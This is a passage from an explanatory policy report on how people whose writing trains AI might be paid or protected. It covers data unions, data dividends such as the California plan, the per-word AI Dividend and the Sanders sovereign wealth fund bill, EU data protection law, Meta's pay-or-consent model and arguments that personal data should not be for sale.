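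The reason for banning cartels applies to data too. A union that controlled nearly all the writing on a subject could charge a price that only the richest developers could pay. Vincent, Prewitt and Li concede that collective action could become a "labor cartel" that harms the market. Exclusive deals would be especially wasteful because data is nonrival. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues against exclusive rights in data in general on this ground. A union that sold the same license to every developer at a moderate price would avoid most of this harm, but it would give up the premium buyers pay for exclusivity.

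### Free riders and passive members

If 5,000 of the forum's 25,000 members stay out of the union, a developer can license their posts, which cover most of the same drugs and symptoms, and ignore the other 20,000 people. The more the union charges, the more attractive the outsiders' posts become. The outsiders also benefit if the union wins better privacy terms for the whole site, so they have little reason to join and pay fees.

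Cochrane and colleagues propose extending some of what an association wins to non-members. If it got a platform to stop selling its members' information to data brokers, the platform would have to stop for all similar users. Payments would go only to members, which would give people a reason to join. Companies could not pay users to stay out or give members worse service.

Garden's default would solve the problem of outsiders by giving everybody a union, but many members might take no interest in it. The American Postal Workers Union represents about 200,000 people, while Facebook had 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada in 2022, nearly a thousand times as many. Garden worries that a small and unrepresentative group could take over a union whose members are mostly passive. Facebook's experiment with user voting gives this concern some support. The company began letting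 users vote on changes to its data policies in 2009 and stopped in 2012 because so few took part. Cochrane and colleagues attribute the low turnout partly to the design, which only let users approve or reject Facebook's proposals.

### Checking what a developer does with the data

A union that has licensed the archive for a seizure-prediction tool needs to know whether the developer also used it to train a general chatbot. The union can't reliably tell this from the model itself. Cochrane and colleagues would have the company train in a computing environment that produces a cryptographic record of which software and data went into each model. Auditors could check the record without seeing the members' conversations or the company's secrets. Apple already uses a related technique, in which its AI servers must prove that they are running publicly inspectable software before an iPhone sends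 them any data.

Proving which software a server runs is easier than proving that a company never used a particular text. The record covers only the systems the company connects to it. Ruth's posts could enter the training data through another source, such as a website that quoted them or an old copy of the archive. An audit works best for data that only one company holds, like chatbot conversations, and worst for anything on the open web.

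### When members disagree

Patients who want better treatments may be eager to license the archive, while others fear that an employer will find out about their illness. A majority vote lets the union decide, but it doesn't resolve the objections of the members who lose. Ruth's brother has no vote because he never joined, even though he appears in the posts.

Freedman considers dividing people into unions by policy or by location. If they join by policy, everyone can choose a union that shares their views. But if Ruth's neighbor belongs to a union that sells location data, a buyer can learn a good deal about Ruth from the neighbor's movements, however strict her own union is. If everyone in an area belongs to the same union, one rule covers both neighbors, but people who disagree with it are still bound by it. Freedman leans towards geographic unions for location data. They would not suit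 a forum whose members live all over the world.

Cochrane and colleagues would let an association sue another whose licenses harm its members. When a regulator groups many associations to face one company, the terms would need approval from a majority of the associations, or from associations representing 75% of the members. Two-thirds of the associations in any one size group (small, medium or large) could block the terms. These rules protect minorities, but they bring back a weaker form of the holdout problem in Calabresi and Melamed's park example.

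Groups can also unintentionally work against each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines what happens when two groups with different aims change their data to influence the same system, for example when one is trying to promote a little-known musician. Companies may be able to exploit such divisions. Vincent and colleagues warn that a company could run its own strike simulations, with much better data than outsiders have, to find out which groups its system depends on and bargain only with them.

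## How would a data dividend be raised and shared out?

A data union has to recruit members, keep them together and control something a developer needs. A data dividend avoids these problems because the state usually collects the money, so Ruth could benefit without joining anything. Its designers must decide what to base companies' payments on, such as the data they hold, the words their models produce, their profits or their shares. They must separately decide who gets the money, which could go to individuals according to what their data is worth, to every resident equally, or to schools and other public services.

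### California's "our data"

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, brought the idea into mainstream politics in his 2019 State of the State speech. He called for a "data dividend" so that Californians could share in the wealth created from their data, but he did not say how to value the data or divide the money. The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), an unofficial team of scholars and practitioners, drew up a plan that it thought the state could implement immediately.

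The group proposed taxing companies on their "data dependence", or how much their business relies on collecting and storing users' data. California would collect the tax much like its existing corporate income tax, using definitions from its privacy act, and would also tax sales of personal data. Later work on the idea suggested using the number of users as a rough measure of data dependence. That suits a social network, whose users supply most of its data, but not an AI developer, because the people whose writing is in its training data may not use its products. If Ruth had never opened the chatbot, she would not be counted as a user, even if the developer had trained on her ten years of posts.

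The money would pay for education, public wifi, computing infrastructure and savings accounts for everyone. The group opposed individual payments partly because AI learns from pooled data, so it preferred the phrase "our data" to "my data." It also feared that a market would push poorer people to sell their privacy to cover basic expenses. It described producing data as collective labor and the tax as a way to recover "unpaid wages."

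The plan included a Data Relations Board to study the data economy and recommend rules. It would have had members from government, industry and citizens' groups, and its own research staff. The board could have reduced a company's tax if the company gave nonpersonal data to a public trust or worked with a data cooperative. The reduction for working with cooperatives would have given companies a financial reason to deal with a body like the forum's union, even without a legal duty to bargain. California did not enact the plan.

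### Why not pay people what their data is worth?

The working group warned that payments based on an estimate of what each person's data is worth could create new inequalities. It cited simulations published in 2019 by Nicholas Vincent, Yichun Li, Renee Zha and Brent Hecht, who tested a range of payment schemes on well-known datasets and algorithms. Some design choices that looked harmless concentrated the payments among a few people or left some demographic groups with much less than others.

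Suppose, for example, that the forum's 25,000 members have written 250 million words and have $100,000 to share. Equal shares would be $4 each. If members were paid by the word, Ruth would get $120 and a member who wrote 1,000 words would get 40 cents. Under the leave-one-out test, almost everyone would get nothing, and a handful of people with very rare conditions would get most of the money. The Shapley value would spread the money somewhat more evenly.

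The payments also depend on how the developer tests its model. If most of the test questions come from adults, parents who wrote about their children's seizures will earn little, even if other parents rely on their posts. This can happen without anyone intending it. Equal payments avoid the problem but remove any link between what people contribute and what they receive.

### A fee on every generated word

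Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, proposed charging companies for what their models generate, at $0.001 per word of text. The fee would apply to organizations with revenue above $10 million a year, and to foreign services of any size so that companies couldn't escape it by moving abroad. The Department of Commerce would collect the money each month and pay it out each quarter in equal shares to all US adults, keeping no more than 1% for its costs. The first payment would be a paper check, to make sure people noticed it.

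The fee would raise a dollar for every thousand words generated. If the companies produced a million words a year for each adult, or roughly ten 300-word answers a day, every adult would receive about $1,000. But if the companies passed the whole fee on to their customers, someone who asked for ten such answers a day would pay about $1,100 a year in higher prices. The dividend would then move money from heavy users of AI to light users, and the companies' owners would bear little of the fee except through lost sales.

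A developer could avoid the fee only by training entirely on private data whose creators had explicitly agreed to AI use when they made it. A developer that licensed nine-tenths of its training text would owe as much as one that licensed none. A license from Ruth's forum would not help either, since she had not agreed to AI use when she wrote her posts. Almost no developer would try to meet such a strict rule, so most would pay the fee and keep collecting data as they do now.

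### Half the shares in the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on June 18, 2026. Each large AI company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury the same number.

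The tax would cover companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models above a set training size. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part. A seven-member commission would run the fund, vote its shares and place representatives on company boards.

Sanders bases his case for the bill on data. Its opening findings attribute the economic value of AI to "humanity's collective intelligence" and list conversations and images alongside books and songs. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Proposes the 'American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act'* (2026), Sanders spoke of "every tweet that you send out, every email that you send out." But the tax does not depend on a company's use of data. A chipmaker that has never trained a model would hand over half its shares, as would a developer that had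 paid for every text it used.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5% of the fund's value could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in the country. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. But the bill only authorizes Congress to spend the money, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing, so a later Congress could choose to make no direct payments.

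The source of the cash is also unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares and would depend on the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. That is 5% of the companies' value. If they paid out 1%, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

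The bill's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and sends residents a yearly payment. The amount varies, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Texas runs a similar fund but gives the money to schools. Alaskans qualify for the payment by living in the state, whether or not they helped produce the oil. The comparison therefore supports equal payments better than it supports the public's claim to own AI. Alaska controlled its oil, but no government owns what people have written, and many of the writers still hold the copyright.

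As of August, the bill had not advanced past its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and he was its only sponsor (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call called it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Sanders's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

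### What would a small levy pay?

A rough calculation for India in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows how little a more ordinary tax might provide. India's digital economy produces about 29 trillion rupees of value a year, or 11.74% of the national total. A 1% levy would raise 290 billion rupees. Shared equally among 1.43 billion residents, that is 203 rupees each a year, or 17 a month. A family of four would receive 68 rupees a month, compared with the 500 a month that PM-KISAN, an existing program for farmers, pays each beneficiary household.

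The gap between this figure and Sanders's $1,000 is partly due to India's lower income. If the digital economy made up the same share of a $30 trillion American economy as it does of India's, a 1% levy would raise about $103 a person. The rest of the gap arises because Sanders would take half of the companies instead of 1% of a year's output. The Indian calculation also covers the whole digital economy, most of which has little to do with training AI. The book therefore puts more weight on protecting people from exclusion and profiling than on sending them cash.

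### Taxing capability that a company cannot explain

A June 2026 proposal returns to the California idea of taxing dependence on data, but measures that dependence by what a company's models can do instead of by its number of users. It presumes that a very capable and profitable AI system owes much of its value to data from the commons, including public websites, open-source code and records of users' behavior. The company can reduce the tax by showing that it obtained the data behind its model's abilities fairly, for example through licenses.

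Suppose an AI system earns $10 billion a year in rents, which are profits beyond what the company needs to stay in the business. The presumption assigns 50% of that to the commons, a placeholder that matches the share in Sanders's bill. If the company then shows that half of the data that mattered came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the amount subject to tax falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

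The saving depends on the tax rate, which isn't given in the example. At 20%, the documentation would cut the company's tax bill from $1 billion to $500 million, so the company would be willing to pay up to $500 million a year for the necessary licenses and records. That is about eight times what Google pays Reddit. A tax of this kind could change how developers get data without banning any source.

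To claim the reduction, a company would list its data sources, show how it obtained each one and how heavily it used it, and run experiments that train a model with and without a source. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and the tax authority would set the rules. Text written by another AI model would carry the obligations of the model that produced it, so a company could not escape the tax by training on a competitor's output. The experiments are the weak point because retraining a leading model several times would be very expensive. The proposal allows for grades of evidence, which would make it workable but also easier to dispute.

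The tax would not necessarily help Ruth. If the forum's owners licensed the archive to a developer, the developer could count it as fairly obtained data, the owners would keep the fee, and the public fund would shrink. Ruth would do better if the forum's members had a union. Data licensed through a union would also lower the developer's tax, so the union could sell something the developer could not easily replace by scraping the site.

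### Is the claim about data at all?

One way to test whether a plan bases its charge on data is to ask whether a developer would owe less if it retrained its models entirely on text licensed from consenting writers.

| Design | What companies pay | Who benefits | Would using only licensed data cut the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California plan | Tax on data dependence and on data sales | Californians, through public services | Only if the company also relied less on its users' data |
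| AI Dividend | Fee per generated word | US adults, equally | Only if all the data is private and its creators agreed to AI use when they made it |
| Sanders bill | Half of the company's shares | US residents, as Congress decides | No |
| Tax on unexplained capability | Part of the company's rents | The public, through national or global funds | Yes, in proportion |
| Indian levy | 1% of digital output | Indian residents, equally | No |

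Only the tax on unexplained capability closely ties the money collected to where the data came from. None of these plans pays Ruth more than a neighbor who has never written anything online. Raghavan and Schneier defend equal payments because nobody can determine whose data matters most to a given model. Better measurement would weaken that defense, but not the argument that citizens should share in the wealth of their country's largest industry, wherever its inputs came from.

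Unlike a claim based on citizenship, a claim based on data also extends beyond national borders. Members of Ruth's forum who live in other countries would get nothing from an American dividend. Raghavan and Schneier answer that American data is the most valuable kind for models used in America, and that other countries can charge fees of their own. This answer works less well for a poor country whose people write a great deal online but buy few AI services. The June 2026 proposal describes one global fund as ideal but national funds that share some revenue by treaty as more realistic.

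AI companies have made their own offers, without referring to anyone's data. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic's main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, but Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) pointed out that most of that 20% consists of older pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff.

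The next day Elon Musk promised every child in America one share of his company SpaceX, which absorbed his AI developer xAI in February. *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) put the value at about $146 a child, or $10.5 billion for 72 million children. If the shares go into the government's new savings accounts for children, as President Trump has said they will, families generally could not sell them for several years. The promise covers only children, so Ruth would not get a share, though any young nephew of hers would.

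Cellini's main objection is that the donors keep control. Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and unlike a private foundation it has no legal duty to pay out 5% a year. If it did pay out 5%, and its shares were worth $100 billion, that would be $5 billion a year, or about $15 per American. Musk controls more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and his share would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. As of late October, Cellini had found no sign that a date had been set for Anthropic's stockholders to vote.

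Musk's promise is a gift to people who qualify by age and country, while Anthropic's fund depends on the company's stated mission and its owners' consent. Neither is based on a claim about data, so neither gives the people who supplied the data any standing to ask for more or to complain if the money goes elsewhere. Public ownership can also leave them without standing. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. The government would then be a shareholder with no special duty to the people who wrote the training data.

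### Would a dividend slow investment or use?

Economists worry that taxes on AI will reduce investment in it and slow its diffusion, meaning its spread through the economy. How serious this is depends on the design, and the Sanders bill shows the danger for investment most clearly. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $10 billion, and the company wants to raise $1 billion from new investors for a project. The investors will want shares worth $1 billion. The company must also give the fund an equal number of shares for nothing. If the project adds v billion dollars to the company's value, the earlier private owners are left holding

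(10 + v) ÷ 2 − 1

billion dollars. They had $5 billion before, so they gain only if v is more than 2. The project has to be worth at least twice what it costs.

This problem would disappear if the company paid for the project out of profits or loans, because the fund would then bear half the cost as well as receive half the gain. But young AI companies depend heavily on new investors. A start-up's backers would also expect it to hand over half its shares once its AI sales passed $200 million. Lawmakers could remove much of the penalty by making the fund pay for its half of any later shares, as other investors do, though the fund would then need cash.

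A tax that slows AI investment would do less harm if companies are building too much. The Congressional Research Service cites projections that AI investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and notes that earlier technology booms often ended in sharp corrections. That risk is also a reason for caution about relying on the dividend, since a fund made up entirely of AI shares would lose value in a correction.

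The main risk of the per-word fee is that it would slow the adoption of AI. Suppose an epilepsy clinic uses a chatbot to draft a 300-word reply to a patient. Generating the text costs under a cent, and the fee adds 30 cents. If the draft is worth 20 cents to the clinic, it stops using the chatbot, and patients lose something that cost almost nothing to provide. Raghavan and Schneier reply that AI writing is so much cheaper than human writing that most uses would survive even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating the text. This is convincing for a company that would otherwise pay a copywriter, but less so for AI agents that write long drafts nobody reads, or for uses that exist only because the text is nearly free.

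A tax on rents avoids both problems in theory. A company that keeps a fixed share of its extra profit will want to maximize that profit whatever the share is, so it has no reason to invest less or raise its prices. The California working group saw data-rich platforms as natural monopolies whose profits come from market power, which would make those profits a good target. In practice, rents are hard to separate from the normal reward for risk, and many AI companies do not yet make a profit, so the tax might raise nothing for years. Critics of the June 2026 proposal might also say that it punishes companies for building better models. The proposal addresses this by letting a company avoid the tax entirely if it documents its data, but that works only if enough licensed data exists at a price developers can pay.

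The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects to the Sanders bill on competition grounds. American law bars one person from serving on the boards of two competing firms, but the bill would place government representatives with identical goals on the boards of rival AI companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

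Ordinary savers would also bear part of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, several large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If the tax took half of that portion, a family with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index could lose up to $20,000. The actual loss would be smaller because the bill covers only the AI part of each company. At Sanders's estimate of about $1,020 a person a year, a family of four would recover the full $20,000 in about five years. Most of the loss would fall on people who own a lot of stock, and an equal payment is worth most, relative to income, to people who own little or none.

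In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) see a good case for taxes on AI, though they accept that these can reduce innovation, push activity abroad or fall on the wrong people. A tax can discourage harmful activity, spread AI's gains more widely and pay for the regulators who oversee the industry. Tax authorities already know how to collect money and audit companies. In the US Senate, a tax bill can also pass by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

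However, Faivre and Cen doubt that taxation is a suitable way to address harms to people's rights, such as the loss of privacy. Ruth's dividend would be the same size whether a developer had used her posts about a new drug or her brother's medical history, and it would not let either of them withdraw their data.

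## Why hold that personal data should not be for sale?

A dividend gives people money without control over their data, while the dignity framing puts control first. Its supporters give several reasons why some of that control should not be for sale, only some of which are objections to money.

### Things people may give but not sell

In the United States, a healthy person may donate a kidney to a stranger but may not sell one. In a 1987 law review article, *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin used the term "market-inalienable" for things that people may give away but may not sell. Her examples were babies, sex and surrogate motherhood, not data. She argued that people cannot flourish, or even have a proper idea of what a person is, if they think of certain parts of life as things that could have a price.

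On this view, payment can change the thing being exchanged. Ruth wrote her posts for other patients. If the forum had paid by the word, a newcomer reading Ruth's account of her first seizure might have wondered whether she was exaggerating for the fee. The objection is weaker when a developer offers money for the archive years later, because Ruth wrote those posts without payment in mind, but it is stronger for posts she has yet to write.

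Radin did not conclude that the law should ban every sale of something personal. People who sell such things often need the money, so a ban can leave them poorer, but allowing the sale can degrade them. She called this the double bind and traced it mainly to inequality. In a later book she argued for "incomplete commodification", which allows some sales under careful regulation, as with paid work.

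### Which reasons are about money?

One reason is that poverty can push people into selling. *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, Radin's later essay on the limits of markets, discusses the idea that some trades are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges", which people make only for lack of a decent alternative. Viljoen sees the same danger in data markets, which would put the most pressure on people who can least afford to refuse the income and make privacy even more of a privilege than it is today. Sellers also tend to underestimate the risk, which grows as buyers combine data from more sources.

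The pressure to sell personal data depends on the price. Few people would give up their privacy for the fractions of a cent that economic models predict for typical data. But payments stay higher when the buyer wants to know about one particular person. An insurer might offer Ruth $200 for all her conversations with the chatbot. The offer would tempt her if she were short of money, and this kind of sale is also the most likely to hurt her later.

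Another reason, which Viljoen finds throughout writing on the dignity side, is to protect what she calls self-formation. People need some freedom from observation to work out what they think and who they want to be, and systems that record, predict and steer their behavior reduce that freedom. Ruth might want to ask a chatbot whether to tell her employer about her epilepsy, but she may not ask if she expects the conversation to end up in a product that employers use. That harm is the same whether or not the company pays her for her data.

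Sharing personal data can harm third parties whether or not the person sharing it is paid. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the example of genetic testing. A customer can agree to let 23andMe keep her genetic data, or take money for it, but her biological relatives share much of that information and haven't consented.

A ban on payment therefore addresses only some of these concerns. It keeps prices out of personal life and removes the temptation for poor people to sell their data. But it does little for Ruth's brother, or for her freedom to ask awkward questions, because a company that gets the data for free can use it in the same ways.

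### What European law protects

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 8, anyone who uses personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on another basis set out in law. People have a right to see data about them and have it corrected, and an independent authority must enforce the rules. The article does not mention ownership, payment or sale.

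The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, went further in its 2019 guidelines on companies that track users and claim to need the data to fulfill their contracts with them. The Board reasoned that because data protection is a fundamental right, personal data cannot be "a tradeable commodity." It added that people may agree to the use of their data but cannot trade away their fundamental rights by doing so.

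The Board's guidelines do not bind courts, and EU lawmakers were more practical in the same year. In their directive on digital content, they also denied that personal data is a commodity, but they gave people who supply data instead of money many of the remedies that paying customers have when a service is faulty.

The GDPR turns the principle into rights that a contract cannot remove. If Ruth has consented to the use of her chats, she can withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawing does not make the earlier use illegal. If the company relies on its legitimate interests instead of her consent, she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can also ask the company to erase the data, with exceptions, such as when freedom of expression or a legal duty requires keeping it. Health data has extra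 protection, so the company would normally need her explicit consent to use what she says about her epilepsy.

None of these rules forbids the company from paying her. If she took $50 for a year of conversations and withdrew her consent in the second month, the company would have to stop using the conversations, so the dispute would be about the money.

### A license that Ruth can always take back

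Porat and Sugarman (2019) described this kind of protection in general terms in *Limited Inalienability Rules*. The holder of a right may transfer it but can always revoke the transfer later without penalty. Porat and Sugarman present this as a compromise between a property rule and a ban on transfer, and note that the law already applies it to a few entitlements.

| Rule | May Ruth let a developer use her data? | May she take money for it? | Can she change her mind? |
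|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes | Yes | Only if the contract allows it |
| Limited inalienability | Yes | Yes | Always, without penalty |
| Market-inalienability | Yes | No | Depends on the terms of the gift |
| Full inalienability | No | No | She has nothing to take back |

People who call data protection "inalienable" often mean the second row, while their opponents attack the third or fourth. The GDPR's consent rules are closest to the second, and the Board's remark about commodities sounds more like the third. Schwartz's hybrid inalienability instead mainly stops the first buyer from passing data on.

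If sellers can revoke the right to use their data, buyers will adjust. A developer that pays $12 in January for a year of chats risks losing them in February, so it might instead pay $1 a month and stop when the permission ends. This works for advertising, where the buyer keeps using the data. It suits AI training less well, because a model keeps what it has learned. If Ruth withdrew her permission after training, the developer would lose little, but the withdrawal would also protect her less.

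### Pay or consent

Meta tested how far a company can go in accepting personal data in place of money. In 2023 the EU's highest court wrote that people who refuse tracking must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee." That November, Meta let European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying for an ad-free subscription, at first €9.99 a month on the web, and using the services free if they consented to personalized advertising. Critics call this model "pay or consent."

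Meta charged users who refused tracking, so consent was worth about €120 a year to anyone who would otherwise have subscribed. Meta was not buying data in the ordinary sense, since nobody received any money. People who could not afford the subscription had to accept tracking or leave.

In an April 2024 opinion on the model, the Board concluded that large platforms would in most cases fail to get valid consent if they offered only these two options. Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, found the opinion's message mixed. The Board appeared to accept a reasonable fee, but it also told platforms to consider a free version that uses less personal data or none.

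The decision against Meta came a year later under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest and most economically important platforms, or "gatekeepers". In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had broken the act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Meta's commitments to give EU users a choice*, it fined Meta €200 million for not offering a service that relied on less personal data. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the decision covered only March to November 2024, when the act was in force and users still had just the two options.

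Meta had by then added a free version with less personalized ads. BEUC, Europe's main consumer federation, objects in its *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) that users reached this option late, after screens whose wording suggested that the later steps mattered less. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Commission warned Meta in June 2025 of possible daily fines. BEUC describes the changes Meta made under this threat as minor.

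In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) accepted Meta's undertaking to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for less personalized ones. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how the options worked in practice. *DMA*, from heise online, noted that the ad-free subscription remains for people who want no tracking.

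After more than two years, European users have a free way to share less data with Meta, but none of them earns anything by sharing more. The outcome also depended on Meta's size, because a smaller company is not a gatekeeper and only has to follow the GDPR's general rules on consent. Most chatbots offer a free opt-out from training that resembles the option the Commission wanted, except that people have to find the setting first.

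### If people can sell their working hours

In a February 2026 Bruegel paper, Heidhues and colleagues reject the idea that a fundamental right rules out trade. Europeans also have a fundamental right to control the movement of their own bodies, yet a road crew can pay a worker to operate a digger during set hours. She can leave mid-shift, but she may lose her pay or her job. If the strict reasoning applied to data also applied here, her wage would be financial coercion to give up freedom of movement, and employing her would violate her rights.

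Nobody accepts that conclusion, because both sides gain from employment and the law limits what an employer may ask. The law prohibits child labor and indentured servitude, and it requires safe workplaces and paid vacations. Heidhues and colleagues want to treat data the same way, banning the most dangerous trades and regulating the rest. Regulators would forbid trade in sensitive data, and would probably stop platforms from targeting children with personalized ads or gambling addicts with offers to gamble. They would also check how a platform presents its options, for instance by testing whether people choose differently when the order or type size changes.

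For ordinary data, a gatekeeper would have to offer three versions of the same service:

- a free version with little tracking
- a subsidized version, in which the platform gives the user a benefit for letting it track them around the internet
- a paid version with no data collection and no ads

The free version gives users their bargaining power. A hypothetical platform earns €30 a year more from a user it can track. Schwartz's Katie would accept tracking for €20 a year, while Marc would want €40. A subscription costs €72 a year, roughly what Meta charged on the web after it cut its price in November 2024.

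| What the platform offers | Katie | Marc |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €72 or consent | Tracked, unpaid | Tracked, unpaid |
| A free version without tracking, and no payments allowed | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| The same free version, with payments allowed | Tracked, paid €20 to €30 | Not tracked |

Under pay or consent, Marc accepts tracking because the €40 it costs him is less than the €72 fee, even though it costs him more than the platform gains. If the law requires a free private version and forbids payment, Katie refuses tracking too, because she gets nothing for agreeing. She and the platform then miss a deal that would have given them €10 to share. Only the third arrangement leads both people to the right choice, with Marc refusing tracking and Katie accepting it.

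In this example, the free default benefits users far more than the payments do. A platform that sets the price will offer Katie little more than €20, which just covers her loss. She is €20 better off than under pay or consent, but she would be equally well off with the free private version and no payment. Marc gains €40 without selling anything.

The money available to pay people for their data is also limited. Heidhues and colleagues estimate that Google and Meta together earned €30 billion to €45 billion of their 2024 profits in Europe. That is €67 to €100 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, and much of it does not depend on tracking.

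The comparison with labor has weak points. Employment is more like a revocable license than a sale, because someone who quits owes no more work, so the comparison supports paying people for data month by month, with a right to stop, better than it supports selling data outright. A work shift also ends, whereas a buyer can keep a copy of the data. Heidhues and colleagues suggest time limits on storage, and advertisers would lose little from these because their data soon goes stale, but such limits would not undo training already done on the data.

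Another difference is that the worker in the digger sells only her own time. If tracking Katie lets the platform learn things about other people that cost them €15, her deal leaves everyone together €5 worse off (30 − 20 − 15). The proposal bans the trade in sensitive data but doesn't solve this problem in general. The ban would prevent the sale of Ruth's conversations about epilepsy, so Bruegel's economists and the dignity camp largely agree on that data. They disagree about her shopping and location data.

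### What Ben would gain from Adam's rights

Viljoen thinks both camps focus on the wrong relationship. They argue over what a company owes the person whose data it collects, which she calls a vertical relation. Data also creates horizontal relations between people who share some feature, like Adam and Ben with their matching tattoo.

Viljoen tells Adam and Ben's story in two versions. In the first, the police photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in prison, and a company uses the picture to build the tool that leads officers to Ben. Giving Adam a right to refuse would help both men, because he would almost certainly use it. The second version is the case of the tattoo website, where Adam hopes his picture will help the police find gang members. Paying him does nothing for Ben. An inalienable right over his own picture doesn't help Ben either, because Adam is content with how the company uses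 it. Both men could have the same interest in keeping a tattoo from marking them as gang members, so Viljoen finds it arbitrary for the law to protect one and ignore the other.

She makes a similar point about a woman called Amy, who is in the first weeks of pregnancy and wants to keep it private. An advertiser could buy the information from Amy's fertility app, or work out from other women's data that she is 95% likely to be pregnant. A right over the app's records would protect Amy only against the purchase.

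Each position also fails by the other's standard. People who own their data may get paid for it, but they accept that companies will know a great deal about them. Inalienable rights let people keep some information private but give them no share of the wealth that companies make from data.

Viljoen proposes instead that people decide collectively what data they produce and for what purposes. She compares two organizations that record every household's water use, down to when people fill a kettle or brush their teeth. Watercorp, a company, could sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg, a public authority, aims to ration water fairly in a drought-prone town where the poorest districts face the greatest risk of shortages. Rules about individual consent or payment treat the two organizations alike.

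They also give an objector little power. A resident who refuses to share her data with Waterorg still lives under its water policy, and the authority can estimate her habits from similar households. If many people refuse, the plan gets worse, and the poorest districts suffer most. Viljoen would let Waterorg collect the data without each household's consent, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes and limits. She points to census bureaus, which work under strict confidentiality rules, and to Barcelona's civic data trust. Individuals would keep some rights, such as protection against being identified from statistics meant to describe a whole population.

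In the case of epilepsy, a public health agency might require seizure records from every patient to find dangerous side effects, and Ruth could not refuse. The law might also forbid employers to infer who has epilepsy, even from the data of people who had consented. Such a ban would do more for her brother than either a property right or a right to withdraw.

Letting the public decide is risky for Ben, because suspected gang members are few and unpopular, and a majority might well vote for the tattoo tool. Viljoen answers that democracy, in her sense, requires people to stand in relation to one another as equals as well as to count votes, and a tool that exposes one group to domination fails that test. It is hard to say who should apply the test to a chatbot, which may learn from writers in almost every country, while Waterorg serves one town. Viljoen lists identifying the relevant public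 among the problems her approach raises.

### Data personalism

*Personal Data as a Human Right* accepts part of this criticism and keeps the language of dignity. The group behind the 2026 proposal, most of whom work at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, draw on Kant's principle that people must never treat one another merely as means, and on Pope Francis's criticism of putting efficiency before human dignity. Their position, which they call data personalism, is that personal data stays bound up with the person it came from even after a company has collected it.

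In practice, this means minimum protections that nobody can sign away. Companies could not trade health, biometric or intimate data freely for profiling or marketing, use manipulative designs to extract data, or leave critical decisions, such as those on credit or medical care, wholly to automated systems without human oversight or consent. Guesses about a person would have the same protection as information she supplied, so a prediction about Ruth's brother would be covered even if he had supplied no data himself.

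One provision of the proposal would treat mass scraping as collection that needs a legitimate, proportionate purpose. The lack of a password would not by itself entitle a developer to take Ruth's posts for AI training. Anyone can read the posts, but few people other than patients would look for them, and nobody used to copy whole forums. The proposal calls such information technically public but practically obscure.

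On money, the proposal differs from both the property framing and a complete ban. It rests on the view that data is an input to production and that it is unfair for platforms to keep nearly all the gains. But individual sales would push vulnerable people to give up protection for cash, so the proposal would instead share benefits through collective funds and tax harmful data practices. It also allows cooperatives and data unions, as long as their deals stay above the minimum. This is quite close to RadicalxChange's "data dignity" program.

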